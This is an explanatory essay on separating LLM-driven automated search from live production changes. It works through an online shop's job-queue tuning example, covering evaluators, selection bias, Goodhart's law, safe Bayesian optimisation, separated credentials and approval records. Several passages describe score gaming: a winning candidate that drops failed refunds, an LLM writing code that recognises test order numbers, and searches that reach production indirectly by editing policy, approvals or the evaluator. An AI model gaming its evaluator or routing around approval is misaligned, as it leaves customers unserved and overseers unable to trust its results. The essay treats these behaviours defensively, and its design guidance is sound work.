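# Keeping AI-driven search separate from live production actions

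## What automated search is and what counts as a live action

Automated search improves a program or a set of settings by generating many variants, testing each one, and building the next round on those that tested best. In recent systems, a large language model (LLM) writes the variants. Some of these systems work on pure mathematics, where a bad result wastes little more than computer time. Others work on infrastructure that people rely on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that developed a more efficient scheduling algorithm for the company's data centres.

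A search ends with a list of variants ranked by score. Putting the top variant into use is a separate step that somebody should decide on. In a badly designed system, nobody makes that decision, because the program that ranks the variants can also install them.

### The search loop

The oldest version of automated search is hill-climbing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the puzzle of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible while avoiding triangles and loops of four. A simple program starts from a random network, adds or removes a link, keeps the change if the score rises, and stops when no small change helps. Newer systems apply the same method to programs. An LLM rewrites a program that builds a network, and other software scores the resulting network. One LLM call takes far more computation than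 adding one link, but the search can often succeed with thousands of times fewer attempts.

A candidate is one change, program or configuration that the search proposes. The evaluator is the program that tests a candidate and returns its fitness score, the number the search is designed to raise. The score measures only what the evaluator checks.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, break the usual loop into five stages:

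1. The software picks a parent from a database of earlier candidates, guided by their scores.
2. It assembles a prompt from the parent's source code, a description of the problem and some instructions.
3. The LLM returns an edited version of the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the new candidate and computes its score.
5. The database stores program and score, and the candidate can now become a parent itself.

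The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times, and no stage needs a person. The search sometimes picks parents other than the best candidate, because always picking the best would make it settle early on one approach. In the settings Ishibashi and colleagues used, 70% of draws come from the top 20% of candidates and 30% from the rest.

Most of the judging happens in the fourth stage, where an evaluator tests each candidate. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides this work into three gates. The evaluator first checks syntax and looks for security violations without running the candidate's core logic. A candidate that fails here receives a very large penalty (minus one trillion in the example) and is not tested further. The evaluator then runs functional tests in an isolated environment and bases the penalty on the share that pass, so the search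 can favour candidates that fail fewer tests, which a plain pass or fail would not allow. Finally, it measures performance, such as speed or memory use. The evaluator combines these results into one score for the search to maximise and returns written notes on what went wrong, which go into later prompts.

According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the language models, the database and the software that builds prompts, but the customer has to design the evaluator. The score therefore reflects what the customer thought to measure. In Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a candidate marked COMPLETED has its scores in the database and has joined the pool of possible parents. The COMPLETED state does not indicate whether the candidate is fit for production.

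### An example: tuning a shop's job queue

An online shop puts work such as sending confirmation emails and issuing refunds into a job queue so that customers don't have to wait for it. Background programs (workers) take the jobs one at a time. Three settings govern the queue: the number of workers, the retry limit (how often a worker tries a failed job again) and the cache lifetime (how long a worker reuses a stored answer, such as a stock level, before fetching a fresh one). The shop lets an automated search tune all three by replaying recorded jobs through a copy of the queue.

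Each candidate is therefore three numbers. Searching over them does not require an LLM, but the same loop would work if the search could also rewrite the queue's code, and the same questions about permission would apply.

The evaluator measures throughput as the number of jobs leaving the queue per second. The highest-scoring candidate sets the retry limit to zero, so the queue discards a job after its first failure and raises no alert. To see why this scores well, suppose the recording holds 10,000 jobs. Of these, 9,700 take one second each. The other 300 hit a slow payment provider, time out twice, after ten seconds each time, and succeed in one second on the third attempt. Twenty workers stay busy throughout.

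| | Retry limit 3 | Retry limit 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total work (worker-seconds) | 16,000 | 12,700 |
| Time to clear the queue | 800 s | 635 s |
| Jobs leaving the queue per second | 12.5 | 15.7 |
| Jobs actually done | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| Jobs actually done per second | 12.5 | 15.3 |

The score rises by about a quarter, and 300 customers get no refund. The last row shows that the bad candidate would still win if the evaluator counted only successful jobs, because abandoning slow jobs frees workers for quick ones. The evaluator would need a separate check that every job eventually succeeds.

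Score gaming, or reward hacking, means getting a high score by exploiting the evaluator without doing the intended task. A common defence is to prevent the search from changing the scoring code. In a Google Cloud tutorial, the LLM may rewrite only the code between two markers, and the scoring function is outside them. The tutorial presents this as a way to optimise without gaming the metric. This stops a candidate from rewriting its own score, but it would not help the shop, whose winning candidate changed only a setting that the search was allowed to change.

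### Reporting, proposing and applying

The loop can do three things with the winning settings. It can report them by printing the three numbers and their score, and do nothing else. It can propose them, for instance by opening a change request ("retry limit: 3 to 0") for someone to approve or reject. Or it can apply them by writing the new retry limit into the queue that serves real customers.

It can be hard to tell the second from the third by looking only at the search. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes a coding assistant that sets up the search, runs it and helps the user integrate the best result into their codebase. The result is still a proposal if that codebase is an engineer's working copy, but the assistant has applied the change if it is a branch that deploys automatically.

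In simpler tuning tools, a setting determines whether the tool only recommends changes or also makes them. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines in units called pods, has an autoscaler that works out how much processor time and memory each pod should request. In "Off" mode, as Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* explains, the autoscaler stores its recommendations without changing the pods. In "Recreate" mode, according to Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling*, it evicts a running pod whenever the pod's resource request has to change. Microsoft's *Monitor queries and improve workload performance with automatic tuning* describes a similar choice for Azure databases, where users can review recommendations and apply them manually or let the service apply them. In Kubernetes, the setting is one word in a configuration file. Anyone who can edit that word can make the autoscaler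 start changing running pods, so permission to edit it deserves as much care as permission to change the pods directly.

### What makes an action live

A live action changes systems, data, money or messages that others depend on. Examples include writing a new retry limit to the shop's production queue, restarting its workers, issuing a refund and emailing a customer. Storing a candidate in the search's own database is not a live action.

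The search side is the environment where software generates and scores candidates but cannot change production. The live side is the production systems and the service that carries out approved changes to them. These names describe what a program can affect, not where it runs. Suppose the shop's evaluator replays a recorded refund job, and the copy of the queue still holds the real payment provider's address and key. The provider may then pay the refund a second time, even though nobody released anything. The search side therefore needs stand-ins for the payment provider and the mail server.

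A search that only reads production data does not change it, but can still expose it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts low-risk reads as well as high-consequence writes as requests that need authorisation. One of the threats it lists is a program that combines a permitted read with a tool for sending data elsewhere. The shop's recorded traffic contains names, addresses and orders, so someone must either allow the search side to hold them or strip them out first. The evaluator's notes on failures also go into later prompts, so an error message that quotes a customer's address will reach whichever company runs the LLM. Some services already restrict reading quite tightly. In Google Cloud's interface for AlphaEvolve, for example, an account with only the general "viewer" role cannot retrieve an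 experiment.

### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, that a particular action or a defined range of actions may go ahead. Either can fail without the other. For example, the shop's tuning program might present a valid credential (a key, token or certificate that lets its holder act under an identity). The credential would identify the program to the queue, but it would not establish that the program may set the retry limit to zero in production.

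Surapani and colleagues add that several parties may be involved in a single request. They call any entity whose authority or accountability matters to the request a principal; here the word means a person, organisation or program whose authority others can grant, limit and record. In the shop, an engineer asks for faster processing, the company sets the policy and issues credentials, an LLM-driven agent breaks the task into steps, and the queue's control service receives the final request. The engineer may ask for something that company policy forbids, and the agent may hold a credential that covers far more than the engineer asked for. Checking only the agent's identity would catch neither problem. The review recommends treating a model's output as one input to the authorisation decision, which another component makes.

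### How a language model calls a tool

An LLM produces text. For that text to have any effect elsewhere, surrounding software has to turn part of it into a request to another program, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for doing so. A server offers tools, and a client connects the server to the model. In outline, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets it out:

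- The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and the arguments it accepts.
- The model selects a tool and supplies arguments, for example `set_retry_limit` with the value 0.
- The client sends these in a `tools/call` request, the server carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model.

The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that a model can find and invoke them automatically. Servers *must* validate inputs, enforce access controls and limit the rate of calls. There *should* also always be a human able to deny a call, but in technical standards "should" means a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. A product can therefore follow the protocol and still let a model call a production tool without human oversight.

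The server, by contrast, can control which tools a caller uses. It may vary the list of tools with the caller's authorisation, so the shop could show its search a tool for reading test results and leave `set_retry_limit` off the list. It must still check each call, because a program can name a tool that was not on its list. The 28 July 2026 version of the protocol makes these checks easier. According to the release post, the protocol no longer has sessions, so each request is independent, and gateways can authorise it by reading the method and tool name from its headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

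A server can also interrupt a call to ask for confirmation. It replies with a request for more input, and the client resends the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this before running a query that would delete data. But the answer arrives from the client like any other message, so it is evidence of a person's consent only if the client actually asked a person.

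### Five controls and the evidence for them

Five controls keep a search from turning its own winner into a live action.

- Separate credentials: the search side holds nothing that works on the live side, where a single execution service holds the production credential, checks each request and performs it.
- Explicit authorisation: someone entitled to decide approves the particular action, or a defined range of actions, before the execution service performs it.
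- Bounded, idempotent actions: the execution service accepts only changes within fixed limits, and carrying out the same request twice has the same effect as carrying it out once.
- Review gates: a change stops at set points until a stated check or a named person passes it.
- Audit trails: a protected record shows who proposed, approved and executed each action, and with what result.

The evidence on these controls is uneven. Much of the case for them is argued from old security principles, and Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the principles they apply is new. Specifications such as MCP's define what software should do but don't show how often it complies. Experiments can measure how often models game a score or misuse a permission, though mostly in test environments, and studies of reviewers can count the faults that people or programs catch. Companies' accounts of their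 own systems show that a design is workable but tend to include little about failures. Incident reports have the opposite bias. They show that a kind of damage can happen but can't give its rate without a count of uneventful runs.

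## Why a high score does not authorise an action

All five controls depend on someone other than the evaluator deciding whether a change goes live. This takes time, and an engineer whose search has just tested 1,000 settings may reasonably ask why it is needed. One reason is that a score does not give permission to act, even if it is exact. Another is that scores can mislead. The best of many noisy results is usually partly luck, a measure tends to lose its meaning once a program optimises it, and an average can hide a rare disaster. Good engineering can reduce these problems, which are worse in some systems than in others.

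### A measurement is not a permission

A score describes a candidate, while an authorisation allows a particular program to make a particular change to a particular system. The score for the shop's three settings is the same whether someone writes them into a test queue, the queue for one country, or the queue for every customer on the busiest day of the year. The shop might well allow the test and forbid the change on the busy day, so that difference can't come from the score.

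Making the evaluator more accurate would not make its score an authorisation. Suppose the evaluator correctly predicts that 60 workers would clear the queue faster than 20, but the shop has promised its payment provider never to open more than 40 connections at once. The shop still may not apply the setting without the provider's agreement.

A person with authority over a system can permit a program to act on scores alone, but the permission still comes from that person. For example, the shop's head of operations could adopt a rule that any setting scoring at least five points above the current one should be applied. A program following that rule would have permission to install those settings without asking anybody. The same score would not authorise the change before she adopted the rule or after she withdrew it.

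JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used AlphaEvolve to speed up code completion. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* quotes a customer testimonial from the company: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

Measurement is not permission, so someone has to decide whether to act on a score, but this doesn't mean the five-point rule is a bad decision. If scores were accurate and covered everything the shop cared about, the rule would be sensible and asking a person each time would be mostly a formality.

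### Selection inflates the winning score

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how, when estimates are imperfect, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. This happens because an option often ranks first partly due to an error in its favour.

The effect appears even with very few options. If three options are all truly worth zero, and each is measured with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler traced the mistake to their simulation. For true values one unit apart, the expected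 disappointment is 0.54, where the original paper had printed 0.22.

Automated searches choose among far more than three options. Klarna, a payments company, explored roughly 6,000 candidates in three weeks with AlphaEvolve, as InfoQ reports. For the shop, 1,000 will do. Suppose its engineers have repaired the evaluator so that it rejects any candidate that loses a job during the replay. A gain of one point now means one per cent more completed jobs per second than the current settings achieve. Candidates' true gains follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, so most candidates change little and half make things worse. Each measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner's prospects then follow in four steps:

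1. A score is a true gain plus an error. Their variances add up to 1² + 2² = 5, so the scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.236 points.
2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 3.24 × 2.236 = 7.2 points.
3. True gains account for one fifth of the variance in the scores. With normal distributions, the expected true gain is the same fraction of the score: 7.2 ÷ 5, or about 1.4 points.
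4. The true gain remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of √(1 × 4 ÷ 5), or about 0.89 points. Zero lies about 1.6 of these standard deviations below the expected gain, which leaves roughly a 5% chance that the winner is worse than no change.

So the evaluator reports a gain of 7.2 points, about 5.8 of which are luck. The five-point rule would have installed this candidate automatically, even though a true gain of five points is almost impossible under these assumptions.

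The same calculation for other sizes of search gives:

| Candidates tested | Average winning score | Expected true gain | Overstatement | Chance that a candidate with this score is worse than no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 3% |

A longer search finds a better candidate, but the score also overstates that candidate's value by more. In this model the top scorer is still the best choice, so the curse is not a reason to avoid searching. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for cases like this, where the score becomes less and less informative about differences among the top candidates while the true gain keeps rising.

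Smith and Winkler recommend correcting estimates with a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each one towards what past experience suggests, as step 3 did. *SAGE* (2026), a method for finding better LLM prompts, applies this to its own winners. It estimated that the true effects of candidate prompts averaged +1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88%. The measurement noise was larger than that standard deviation, so the adjustment removed more than half of any lead over the average. The correction depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. In simulations, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found no remaining bias when the assumed distribution matched the one used to generate the effects, but the shop would have to estimate the distribution from its own earlier changes.

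It could also retest the winner on recordings that weren't used to choose it. The average of 16 such tests would have an error of only half a point, and would probably be much closer to 1.4 than to 7.2.

### Goodhart's law in the job queue

Random error is the mildest way a score can diverge from a goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in the job queue.

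The regressional variant is another name for the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, by "just" using Bayes. These views are compatible because the shop can predict the gap between 7.2 and 1.4 even though it can't prevent it.

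Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the evaluator relies on a simplification that works only in the ordinary range. The shop's stand-in for the payment provider might always answer within one second, which is accurate enough for 20 workers. With 400 workers, the real provider would slow down or refuse requests but the stand-in would not, so the search would keep adding workers. In other cases the relationship changes abruptly. In the shop's recording, the number of jobs leaving the queue equals the number completed as long as the retry limit is at least two. Below that, the two numbers differ, as they did when the limit was zero.

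Extreme values can also come from faulty measurement. Suppose one setting in 500 crashes the copy of the queue after 30 seconds, and a bug makes the evaluator count all 10,000 jobs as complete. It will report 333 jobs per second, which is higher than any correctly measured candidate can score. The chance of including such a setting is about 2% in a search of ten candidates and 86% in a search of 1,000. Retesting the winner would not expose the fault, because the same setting would crash the copy again.

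This reverses the reassuring trend in the table above, where larger searches carried less risk. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general version in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Harder selection does little damage when errors follow a normal distribution, but it can make the outcome worse when very large errors are more common than very large true gains, as they can be under a power law. As a rough guide for such cases, even if score and goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting a smaller group than the top 14% of candidates can backfire, and the winner of 1,000 is in the top 0.1%. The shop can't tell from ordinary scores which kind of error it has, because the damaging ones are rare.

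In the causal variant, acting on the measure changes the system being measured. The shop's evaluator replays a fixed recording of customers' behaviour under the old settings. Suppose a new cache lifetime makes the website show refunds as pending for ten minutes longer. Real customers will press the refund button again or write to support, and both create new jobs that the recording doesn't include. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard testing on fixed datasets as a major flaw for any algorithm that changes its surroundings once deployed.

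Adversarial failures involve another party with its own goals. In one form, a principal rewards an agent for raising the measure, and the agent changes something the principal had assumed would stay constant. An LLM told to raise throughput and allowed to rewrite the queue's code is in a similar position. It might write code that recognises the recorded order numbers and skips their confirmation emails. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes searches for faster graphics-processor programs. The searches simply kept whichever program scored higher, and the winners repeatedly contained branches that recognised the test configurations.

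Bayesian adjustment addresses only the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The other variants require someone to notice that the evaluator is missing something, which is hard to tell from the score.

### A rare loss can outweigh an average gain

Even an accurate average can be a poor basis for action when one possible outcome is very costly and permanent. If each point of throughput saves the shop €2,000 a year in server costs, the winning candidate's expected true gain of 1.4 points is worth €2,800 a year.

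Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that the payment provider fails completely on a busy day. The current settings would hold the waiting orders until the provider recovered. The new settings would discard thousands of orders that nobody could reconstruct, at a cost of €500,000. The expected loss is 1% of €500,000, or €5,000 a year, so the change leaves the shop €2,200 a year worse off on average, even though it would look like a success in 99 years out of 100.

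The change breaks even if the annual chance of the loss is 0.56% (€2,800 ÷ €500,000). Testing could hardly establish that the real chance is lower, because 95% confidence would require about 530 independent simulated years without a loss. A recording of one normal day contains no information about a complete failure of the provider, however often the evaluator replays it. Someone has to estimate the risk from other knowledge, such as the provider's history, and decide whether the shop and its customers should bear it.

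A recoverable loss would change the answer. If the queue kept a copy of every discarded order, and staff could restore them all for €20,000, the expected loss would fall to €200 a year. Applying the candidate would then be worth €2,600 a year, even though its score would be the same.

This argument supports a separate decision only where a mistake would be serious or permanent. Where mistakes are minor and reversible, it may be better, by the same arithmetic, to apply winners automatically and accept an occasional failure. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues make a similar distinction for robotics and medicine in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). If a crash would destroy the robot, or a bad setting would harm a patient, the search should avoid any failure. If a crash only wastes an experimental run, a few are acceptable, because bolder exploration can lead to a better result.

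### Better evaluators, hard constraints and safe optimisation

Engineers who want to automate more can reply that these are mostly arguments against bad evaluators, and reducing noise does make a large difference. If the shop averaged 16 independent tests of every candidate, the error would fall from 2 points to half a point. The best of 1,000 candidates would then score about 3.6 and have an expected true gain of 2.9, twice as much as before, with a negligible chance of being worse than no change.

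Some evaluators can also check correctness with little effort. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used LLM-driven searches on ten problems in computer systems, including scheduling and network control. One search found a method of spreading an AI model's work across processors that ran 13 times faster than the best known baseline and balanced the load equally well. Cheng and colleagues argue that such problems suit automated search because their important properties are easy to test, such as whether a load balancer schedules every task. The check the shop lacked, that every job eventually succeeds, is also easy to run. But most of the scoring took place in simulators, and the paper acknowledges that it is difficult to build simulators of complex systems that are faithful and take few resources to run. It concludes that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators".

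Hard constraints are a further defence because they remove any candidate that violates them, however fast it is. If failed jobs only lower the score, a fast enough candidate can make up for them. Of the search tools that Cheng and colleagues compared, ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that pass a correctness check, while OpenEvolve has no such requirement. Klarna required its candidates to reproduce results bit for bit because of financial regulation. Constraints like these would have ruled out the zero retry limit, but they would not have stopped the customers pressing the refund button twice unless someone had foreseen it.

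The most rigorous reply comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which tries to find good settings without ever testing a dangerous one. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an influential method called SafeOpt. People first specify which settings it may consider, the minimum acceptable result and at least one setting that they already know to be safe. SafeOpt then repeats the following steps:

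1. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives upper and lower bounds on the likely result at each setting.
2. It takes the lower bound at a setting it already considers safe and subtracts the most that the result could fall between there and a new setting. If the remainder still meets the minimum, it adds the new setting to the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, it looks at settings that might be the best and settings that might help to extend the set. It tests the one whose result is most uncertain.

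Suppose the shop requires at least 9 completed jobs per second and knows that adding or removing one worker changes the rate by at most 0.7. With 20 workers, the lower bound on the rate is 12.5, which is 3.5 above the minimum. That margin covers a change of five workers, so SafeOpt may test anything from 15 to 25. If a test with 25 workers gives a lower bound of 15.3, the margin grows to 6.3 and the range extends to 34 workers.

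Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every setting SafeOpt tests will meet the minimum. After enough tests, it will also identify a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. It may never find the best setting overall, because it can't cross an unsafe region to reach it. In trials on simulated functions, film ratings and recorded data from spinal stimulation in rats, SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe option. A standard method without the safety rule chose one much sooner.

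The proof requires a known limit on how steeply results can change, bounded noise, and a known limit on how irregular the underlying function is. In practice, the last causes the most trouble. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretically justified bounds with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. When they used one such rule to run SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function, 2,862 runs broke the safety limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that engineers currently cannot derive the limit on irregularity from what they typically know.

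Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant whose safety doesn't depend on the limit on irregularity, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the limit from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting method. Neither can protect anything the shop hasn't measured. A retry limit of zero would have met a minimum of 9 completed jobs per second, because it completes more jobs per second even though it leaves refunds unpaid.

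### Choosing within an authorised range

SafeOpt is consistent with the claim that a score can't authorise anything, even though good results let it try settings that were previously off limits. People choose which settings it may consider and the minimum each must meet. The measurements show which of those settings meet the minimum, but they can't add a setting to the list or lower the minimum.

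A program may use a score to choose among actions that a principal has already authorised, but a high score doesn't authorise any others. An autoscaler with fixed limits works this way. The head of operations allows between 10 and 40 workers, and the program picks a number based on the current load, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Nobody needs to approve each choice because she has already approved the whole range. If the data suggest that 60 workers would be better, the program can include that evidence in a request to raise the limit, which she can accept or refuse.

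A person who approves a range accepts every setting in it, including ones she would never have picked herself, because a search may settle on any of them. Each added range also multiplies the number of possible combinations. If she allows 10 to 40 workers, a retry limit of 2 to 5 and a cache lifetime of 0 to 60 whole seconds, she has authorised 7,564 combinations. Some of these run 40 workers and try a failing payment up to six times, which could overwhelm a provider that is already struggling. If that is unacceptable, she needs a limit on total payment attempts as well as one on each setting.

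A rule that changes its own limits needs particular care. Suppose someone lets the program raise the maximum number of workers by 10% whenever the best setting is at that maximum. After ten increases, a maximum of 40 workers becomes 104. Each increase followed the approved rule, so whoever approved it authorised every number of workers it could eventually reach.

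## Separate credentials and explicit authorisation

The head of operations can choose a sensible range with a maximum of 40 workers, but the search can still set 60 if it has access to a credential that allows it. The shop therefore needs a search that can't change the live queue, and a separate program that can change it but acts only on a decision it can verify. Most of the reasoning behind this arrangement dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers had to let many people share one computer.

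### The original arguments

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for controlling who can use or change information in a shared computer. Four of them bear directly on automated search:

- Least privilege: every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission.
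- Complete mediation: the system checks every access for authority. Designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that remember an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, an action needs two keys, held by different people or programs, so that one mistake or deception is not enough. Banks do this with safe-deposit boxes.
- Fail-safe defaults: a program has no access unless someone grants it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks a legitimate request, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets a bad request through, and may go unnoticed.

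Saltzer and Schroeder also show how to look for indirect routes. To find out whether a user could ever open a certain file, one must check whether he may open it now, whether he may change its access rules, whether he may change who controls those rules, and so on. The shop's search might have no permission to write to the live queue but still be able to edit the policy on which changes need approval, or the record of what people have approved. Either edit would give it access to the live queue in two steps. Editing the evaluator is a slower route to the live queue, because the people who approve changes rely on the evaluator's results.

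David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses guard against fraud and error largely through separation of duty, which divides a transaction among several people. In a purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and another authorises the payment. An employee would then need a colleague's help to pay for goods that never arrived. Their model also bars whoever certifies a program from running it. A search that writes, scores and installs a change performs all of these duties itself. Dividing the duties among several programs helps only if the programs are independent, because separation of duty offers little protection against collusion.

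The third argument comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) that let customers name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

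Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and had no way to specify which it was using. A special check for the billing file would not have solved this, because the directory contained other sensitive files and could gain more. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and permit the holder to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not select it as the output.

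The shop's execution service could fail the same way the compiler did. The service's credential works on every queue the company runs, and each request names a target. If the service uses its own credential on whichever target is named, the search effectively has that credential too.

### Two identities and an approver

The search and the execution service have separate identities. The search adds its proposals to a list, and only the execution service's credential can change the live queue. That service does not generate candidates, run a language model or use scores. A duty engineer appointed by the head of operations approves or rejects proposals under a third identity.

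| | Search | Duty engineer | Execution service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of recorded jobs | Read | Read | No access |
| Evaluator | Submit candidates, receive scores | Read | No access |
| Proposals | Add | Read | Read |
| Policy on who may approve what | Read | Read | Read |
| Approval record | No access | Add | Read, mark as used |
| Live queue settings | No access | Read | Read, change |

Only the head of operations can edit the policy, and only the evaluator's maintainers can edit the evaluator.

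A change to the live queue now needs both an approval and the production credential, and no single identity has both. An attacker who takes over the search can do no worse to the live side than add misleading proposals. Someone who steals the duty engineer's login could approve a bad proposal, but only of a kind the execution service accepts. A takeover of the execution service remains serious because it holds the production credential. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend keeping protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line, since unwanted access paths don't show up in normal use. A service that only checks approvals and writes three settings meets that standard far more easily than an LLM-driven search.

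The check also has to run outside the program it restrains. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes checks inside an agent's own process as the weakest common approach, because the same fault can disable both the agent and the check. If the shop put its approval check into the search program, a search that rewrites code might remove it. Oswal and Cadeddu also warn against lending an agent a person's credential, because every log would then record the agent's actions as that person's. Their system gives each agent its own credential, which expires within minutes. They work for a company that builds such a system, and they explain their design choices but don't report measured results.

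Companies that handle payment cards already have to divide their systems similarly. Requirement 6.5 of PCI DSS version 4, the card industry's security standard, requires access controls that separate production from development and test environments. It also requires separate roles, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production, and generally bars real card numbers from test environments. Small firms may let one person fill several roles if they add procedures that preserve accountability. These rules would cover the shop's search if its recordings contained card numbers, but they don't specify how a program should prove that somebody approved a particular change.

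### One authorisation, field by field

Suppose the search proposes 28 workers, a retry limit of 3 and a cache lifetime of 20 seconds. The duty engineer approves, and the approval record gains an entry like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Approver | Duty engineer, 7 October 2026, 14:05 |
| Candidate hash | 9f2c… (64 characters in full) |
| Target | Live job queue, Ireland |
| Parameters | 28 workers, retry limit 3, cache lifetime 20 seconds |
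| Expected current state | Settings version 57: 20 workers, retry limit 3, cache lifetime 30 seconds |
| Expiry | 16:05 the same day |
| Permitted uses | One |

The approver's identity has to come from a login, because the search could put any name in the text of a request. The execution service then checks whether the policy entitles that person to approve changes to the Irish queue.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. Here the candidate is only three numbers, so the hash adds little to the parameters. It matters much more when the candidate is code. The hash then identifies the exact code, and the parameters specify how the service installs it, for instance on how many machines. But a hash covers only what goes into it, so if the code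 downloads the latest version of a library whenever it starts, the library can change without changing the hash. The hash should therefore cover the complete package, including its libraries and settings.

Naming the target in the approval prevents the Tymshare accident, because the service uses its credential only on the queue that the duty engineer approved, even if a request names another. Limiting the approval to particular parameters narrows the permission further. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that permission to reach a payments service does not specify which payments a program may make. Similarly, permission to change the queue's settings would allow the retry limit to be set to zero.

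The expected current state field prevents the service from overwriting other people's changes. Suppose that at 14:30 another engineer sees the payment provider struggling and cuts the number of workers to 12, which creates version 58. The service then refuses to raise the number to 28, which would undo the engineer's change, because it finds version 58 instead of the expected version 57.

Expiry limits how far conditions can drift between the decision and the action, and single use prevents the action from being repeated. If staff install the new settings, dislike the result and restore the old ones by 15:00, a second copy of the request could reinstall the settings they had withdrawn. A service that compares version numbers would catch this, but one that compares only the values would not, because the old values are back in place. Both fields have old precedents in Saltzer and Schroeder,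 who describe passwords that work once and passwords that expire to limit the usefulness of a stolen one.

When a request arrives, the execution service goes through these steps:

1. It confirms that the approval came from the duty engineer's login and that the policy covers this target.
2. It computes the hash of the candidate it has received and compares it with the approved hash.
3. It compares the requested target and parameters with the approved ones.
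4. It confirms that the approval has not expired.
5. It marks the approval as used, in an operation that only one request can win.
6. It writes the new settings on condition that the queue still has version 57.

If any check fails, the service leaves the queue unchanged and reports the reason. The fifth step comes before the sixth because two copies of a request could otherwise both find the approval unused. But in this order, a crash between the two steps uses up the approval without changing anything, and someone has to approve again. The condition in the sixth step guards against another engineer changing the settings after the service reads them but before it writes them.

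### Why "approve the best candidate" fails

If the duty engineer saves time by approving "the best candidate" and letting the service look up which one that is, the best candidate can change between the approval and the action. Suppose 800 candidates have run when the engineer checks which is best, and the search reaches 1,000 before the service acts. If the candidates are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 20% chance that the best is one of the last 200, which the engineer never saw. In a search that builds on its earlier successes, later candidates tend to be better, so the chance is higher.

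The search would then have selected the live action by fitness score. The new top-scoring candidate may have a different retry limit, or contain code that nobody has read. It may also score highest because of a fault in the evaluator, and this becomes more likely as the search goes on.

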